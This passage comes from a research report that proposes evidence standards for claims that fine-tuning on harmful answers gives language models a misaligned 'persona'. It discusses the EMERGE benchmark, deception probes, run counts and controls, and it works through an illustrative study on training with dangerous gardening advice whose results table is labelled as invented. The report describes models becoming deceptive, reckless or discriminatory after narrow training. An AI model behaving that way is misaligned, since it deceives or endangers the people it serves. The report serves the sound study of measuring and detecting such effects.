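A team does not have to work through the levels in order. It can have good causal evidence about a narrow mechanism without showing that anyone comes to harm. The cause can also lie outside the model, in the training data or the prompt, so a matched control can provide causal evidence that harmful answers made a model worse without showing that a persona mediated the effect.

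The claim that a model gives more misaligned answers than its control and the claim that a trait has changed across many settings both need behavioural evidence, though the second needs much more. The claim that an internal persona is the cause needs causal evidence. Functional evidence concerns how much the change matters, whatever its cause, so these levels of evidence do not match the three strengths of persona claim one to one.

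Gupta and colleagues also provide a checklist, in which they ask authors to list two to five other explanations, check the judge against human labels, and justify their number of independent trials. But they count generated answers and judge samples as trials and set no minimum number of training runs. This is a serious gap for persona claims, since thousands of answers from one run would meet the requirement.

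### What EMERGE measures

In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published EMERGE, a benchmark for the behavioural side of persona claims. It covers eight behaviours, with about 400 test items and a separate rubric for each, for a total of 3,202 items. They used it to test eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, the controls learned good answers to the same requests.

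The team sorted the test items into 15 categories and dropped every item whose subject appeared in the training data. They did not score a behaviour if fewer than 100 items remained. After training on wrong science answers, for example, only 49 of the 400 items on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons remained, so they did not score that behaviour.

If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, EMERGE calculates the shift as

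Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The shift is the share of the possible worsening that took place, so it can make a modest change look dramatic when the starting rate is high. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers to about 70% of the relevant items, and fine-tuning added 12 percentage points on average. The formula turns that increase into a shift of 0.425. Readers therefore need the raw rates too, which the team reports.

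Across all models and behaviours, the average shift was 0.233 after training on harmful answers and -0.023 in the controls, which were trained on good answers. This is strong evidence that the harmful answers made the models worse, rather than the subject or format. But the control training was not always neutral. It improved the models' deception score by 0.114, about a fifth of the 0.543 gap between treated models and controls on that behaviour. Researchers can detect this effect only if they test the original model as well as a control.

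One control failed when training on secure code shifted Ministral-3-14B by 0.275, which is more than the average shift after harmful training for six of the eight models. Secure code is also the only control in the benchmark that uses different requests from its harmful counterpart.

EMERGE detects changes that Betley's eight questions miss. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

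The behaviours also tend to rise together. After the team subtracted each dataset's average, a single component accounted for 77.5% of the remaining variation. Much of that variation is between models, which allows a simpler explanation than one bad character: a model that fine-tuning changes easily could score worse on everything without having acquired a persona.

The judging is harder to trust. One person labelled 425 answers blind, and on the part held back for testing, the two judges' agreement with that person averaged κ = 0.59 and 0.60, much lower than their agreement with each other (0.80). The labelled set contained many hard cases, but reweighting it to resemble the full set of answers did not raise the agreement with the person. The ranking of the models was stable, however. The rankings under 15 combinations of thresholds all had a correlation of at least 0.976 with the main ranking,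 and 0.976 is the value produced by swapping two neighbouring models.

EMERGE's main limitation is that it trained each model on each dataset only once, so a model's score on any one dataset is a single observation.

### A standard for each strength of claim

The table below lists a proposed standard for each claim. Matched answers, blind human labels, checks across thresholds and causal interventions come from Gupta and colleagues and EMERGE. The specific numbers and the requirements for questions written by another team and an independent replication are this report's own proposals.

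| | More misaligned than the control | A trait has changed | An internal persona is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | At least six per arm | Six per arm, in three model families if the claim covers models in general | Six per intervention, in two model families |
| Questions | A fixed, published set | At least 200 from another team, outside the training subject | The same, plus harmless subjects |
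| Controls | The original model, and good answers matched for length and format | Also harmless data that are equally unfamiliar | Also random directions that carry as much activity |
| Judging | Two people label 200 answers per arm without knowing the arm | Raters also try to recognise the predicted trait | The same |
| Scoring choices | Same direction under every reasonable judge and threshold | The same | The same |
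| Smallest effect | Fixed in advance, well above the judge's error rate | Fixed for each trait | Fixed as a share of the misalignment removed |
| Independent repeat | New seeds | New seeds and new data that should produce the same trait | The same intervention on another team's model |

A team can make a narrower causal claim without meeting every requirement in the third column. For example, it can show that a direction contributes to misaligned answers without showing that the direction represents a character.

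The minimum of six runs comes partly from a test in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards. The test pairs each treated run with the control run that has the same seed, then calculates how often such a large total difference would arise if each pair were equally likely to favour either arm. With five pairs, the differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. Even if all five favour the same arm, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Six pairs can give 2/64, or 0.03. Unlike a t-test, this test does not require the runs to follow a bell curve.

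The case for 200 questions rests on how errors combine. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of agent in small grid worlds, using the same 30 seeds for both, and separates variation between seeds from variation between maps. Persona researchers could do the same with questions in place of maps. For R runs, Q questions and A answers to each question, the variance of the average rate is

σ²(runs)/R + σ²(questions)/Q + σ²(runs × questions)/RQ + σ²(answers)/RQA

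The third term covers questions that affect some runs more than others. Suppose the four standard deviations are 5, 20, 10 and 33 percentage points. Six runs with 100 answers to each of eight questions give a standard error of 7.5 points. Six runs with four answers to each of 200 questions give 2.5 points, although both designs use 4,800 answers. If the claim covers only the fixed set of questions, the second term drops out.

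Human labels are necessary because a judge can be consistent without being accurate. When Schreiber and Goldstein had their judge score the same answers again, 94% of the scores were identical, but its agreement with a second judge was only moderate (κ = 0.65). *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* sets a good example by reporting results at thresholds from 50 to 90 on its scale. The rates changed with the threshold, but the difference between the rates before and after fine-tuning followed the same pattern in all four models and three tasks.

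For causal claims, the controls should include harmless text that resembles the supposed trait. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception from a model's activations. When a user asked for sarcasm or for wrong answers as a game, the probes classified at least 87% of the honest replies as deceptive. A "malicious persona" direction could fail in the same way, so researchers should check that it stays inactive when a model translates a threat or helps an actor rehearse a villain's lines.

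Researchers should also test the direction in models trained on differently formatted data. Li and colleagues found that directions from models trained on advice or general chat closely resembled one another, but had low and sometimes negative similarity to directions from models trained on code. Even when an intervention succeeds, Nadaf notes that nobody has settled whether such methods remove misalignment or only suppress it. One way to look for remaining misalignment would be to give the treated model the contextual cues that Dubiński's team used.

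### How many runs are enough

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises researchers to run a small pilot, measure how much the runs vary, and decide on the smallest difference they would care about. For two separate groups, a standard formula then gives the number of runs needed in each arm for 80% power:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/D)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/D)²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and D is the smallest difference of interest. If s is 5 points, the formula gives 3.9 runs for a 10-point difference and 15.7 for a 5-point difference. The formula treats s as known, but researchers have to estimate it, which raises the numbers to 6 and 17.

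| Smallest difference | Runs per arm if s = 5 points | Runs per arm if s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 6 |
| 10 points | 6 | 17 |
| 5 points | 17 | 64 |

If results across runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, three runs per arm, a common choice in persona studies, are enough to detect a difference as large as Betley's 20 points. They would detect a 10-point difference slightly less than half the time and a 5-point difference about 16% of the time.

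The 5-point figure is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against results from Africa and Mani, who trained misaligned models further using five methods. The change in the misalignment rate had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 5.9 points, depending on the method, although this mixes differences between seeds with differences between models. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tune and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss, which also suggests runs can be fairly alike.

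Some persona effects, such as the Hitler persona in Dubiński's ten runs, vary far more between runs than others. If runs had a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 140 runs per arm. When results vary this much, reporting how many runs produced the persona is more useful than reporting an average.

Small pilots can also mislead. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two groups of five runs of the same reinforcement learning program and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports a similar false positive with p = 0.0016.

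Colas and colleagues show that five pilot runs can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%. In their example, a researcher who made this error would plan for 7 runs per group when 17 were needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main study than the formula gives. Few persona teams can do 20 runs just for planning, but if every team published the rate for each seed, others could use those figures in place of their own pilot runs.

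### One study worked through

Suppose a team notices in one exploratory run that a model trained on dangerous gardening advice seems careless about other people's safety when it answers unrelated questions. The team wants to claim that the training made the model generally reckless.

It prepares three sets of answers to the same 6,000 gardening requests. One set is dangerous. Another is correct and matches the dangerous answers in length. The third is also correct but uses invented plant names, so that its answers are about as hard for the model to predict as the dangerous ones. The invented names should disturb the model without suggesting anything bad about the writer.

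A team's ten pilot runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the team decides that a difference below 10 points would not justify talk of a changed character. The formula calls for six runs per arm, but the pilot figure may be too low, so the team plans eight, which would still give about 80% power if the true standard deviation were 6.5 points. Another team writes 200 questions unrelated to gardening, chemicals or tools. 24 models answer each question four times, giving 19,200 answers.

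The team also writes down how it expects a reckless character to talk. The character should dismiss small risks to other people, even when planning a picnic, but should be no crueller and no less honest than the controls. The team preregisters all of this, then trains the models with new seeds. The results below are invented for illustration.

| Training answers | Misalignment rate in each of eight runs (%) | Average |
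|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 21, 24 | 16.4% |
| Correct, invented plant names | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 | 4.5% |
| Correct, ordinary | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.8% |

The dangerous answers raised the rate by 15.6 points over ordinary correct answers, but unfamiliar wording alone raised it by 3.8. That leaves 11.9 points for the dangerous content, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.7 to 16.1. If the questions vary as much as in the earlier example, counting the choice of questions as a source of error widens the interval to roughly 7 to 17. The team can say that the dangerous content made the model more misaligned, but not yet that the effect reaches the 10 points it had set.

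To test for a character, raters read two answers to the same harmless question, one from a treated model and one from its control, and pick the more reckless one. If they pick the treated model more often than chance for each of the eight seeds, the p-value is 2/2⁸, or 0.008. Before training, the team also lists the results that would count against a character.

| Result | Claim it would count against |
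|---|---|
| The whole interval lies below 10 points | A change large enough to matter |
| Extra false alarms by the judge explain the gap | Any real difference between the arms |
| The bad answers are nearly all about physical safety | A general trait |
| The model also fails plain multiple-choice questions about the risks | Recklessness rather than lost knowledge |
| Raters can't recognise the character on harmless subjects | A character rather than a habit of giving harmful answers |
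| Cruelty and dishonesty rise just as much | Recklessness in particular |
| With the persona direction blocked, the model learns the dangerous advice and is just as reckless elsewhere | That direction as the cause |

If blocking the direction also stopped the model from learning the dangerous advice, the result would not be evidence for or against the persona, as in Nadaf's experiment.

Null results also need careful wording. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that when none of eight runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%. Eight runs without the effect would therefore not show that dangerous gardening advice is safe to train on, though they would rule out an effect that appears in most runs.

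### Precaution, exploration and cost

Waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that opponents of rules on tobacco and fossil fuels delayed action for years by calling for more evidence. In 1965, a doctor testifying on tobacco told the US Congress that it should not act without reasonably positive evidence. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems, so requiring settled science before anyone may act would reward them for disclosing little.

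Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how they do it, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and allow outside assessment. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind. They argue that it is a reason to adopt the second kind, because such rules impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. The same argument would support a duty to keep withdrawn models available for replication, which is not among the 15 measures of this kind that they list.

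The standards proposed here apply to what researchers may claim, not to when anyone may act. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a fine-tuning service produces dangerous models, and the harm would cost 100 million dollars. The expected loss is 20 million, so any measure that prevents the harm for less than that is worth taking. This would justify spending 1 million on extra testing, but not closing the service at a cost of 50 million. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues would accept behavioural evidence as grounds for monitoring and incident reporting, so long as nobody describes uncertain results as settled.

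Claims about remedies need at least as much evidence as claims about dangers, because weak evidence can make a model seem safer than it is. Rao and colleagues saw rapid recovery before they matched answer lengths. A company that relied on that result could have released a model that was still easy to misalign.

Another objection is that strict standards would stifle discovery. Experts found Betley's result highly unexpected, so a field that ran only planned tests might well have missed it. But exploratory work needs no minimum number of runs, and a single strange model can be worth publishing. Gupta and colleagues ask only that authors label such work as exploratory and keep their conclusions tentative. In priming, the problem arose because researchers and readers treated striking first results as established facts. The gardening team could explore freely before registering its plan because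 its final test used new seeds and questions.

The hardest objection to answer is that repeated runs take too much compute. Domingues and colleagues tested 104 combinations of model and dataset with one run per arm, which took 208 fine-tunes, including the controls. With six runs per arm, the same number of fine-tunes would have covered only 17 combinations. That would have been a worse way to learn which models are generally vulnerable, since each model's average already pools many runs.

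A team can split its budget between two stages. It first runs one broad sweep, then picks the few combinations it wants to name in its conclusions and retrains them with at least six new seeds per arm. It should leave the original runs out of the second estimate, because it chose those combinations for their striking results in the sweep. A team that can't afford the second stage can still publish the sweep, as long as it makes claims only about averages across combinations.
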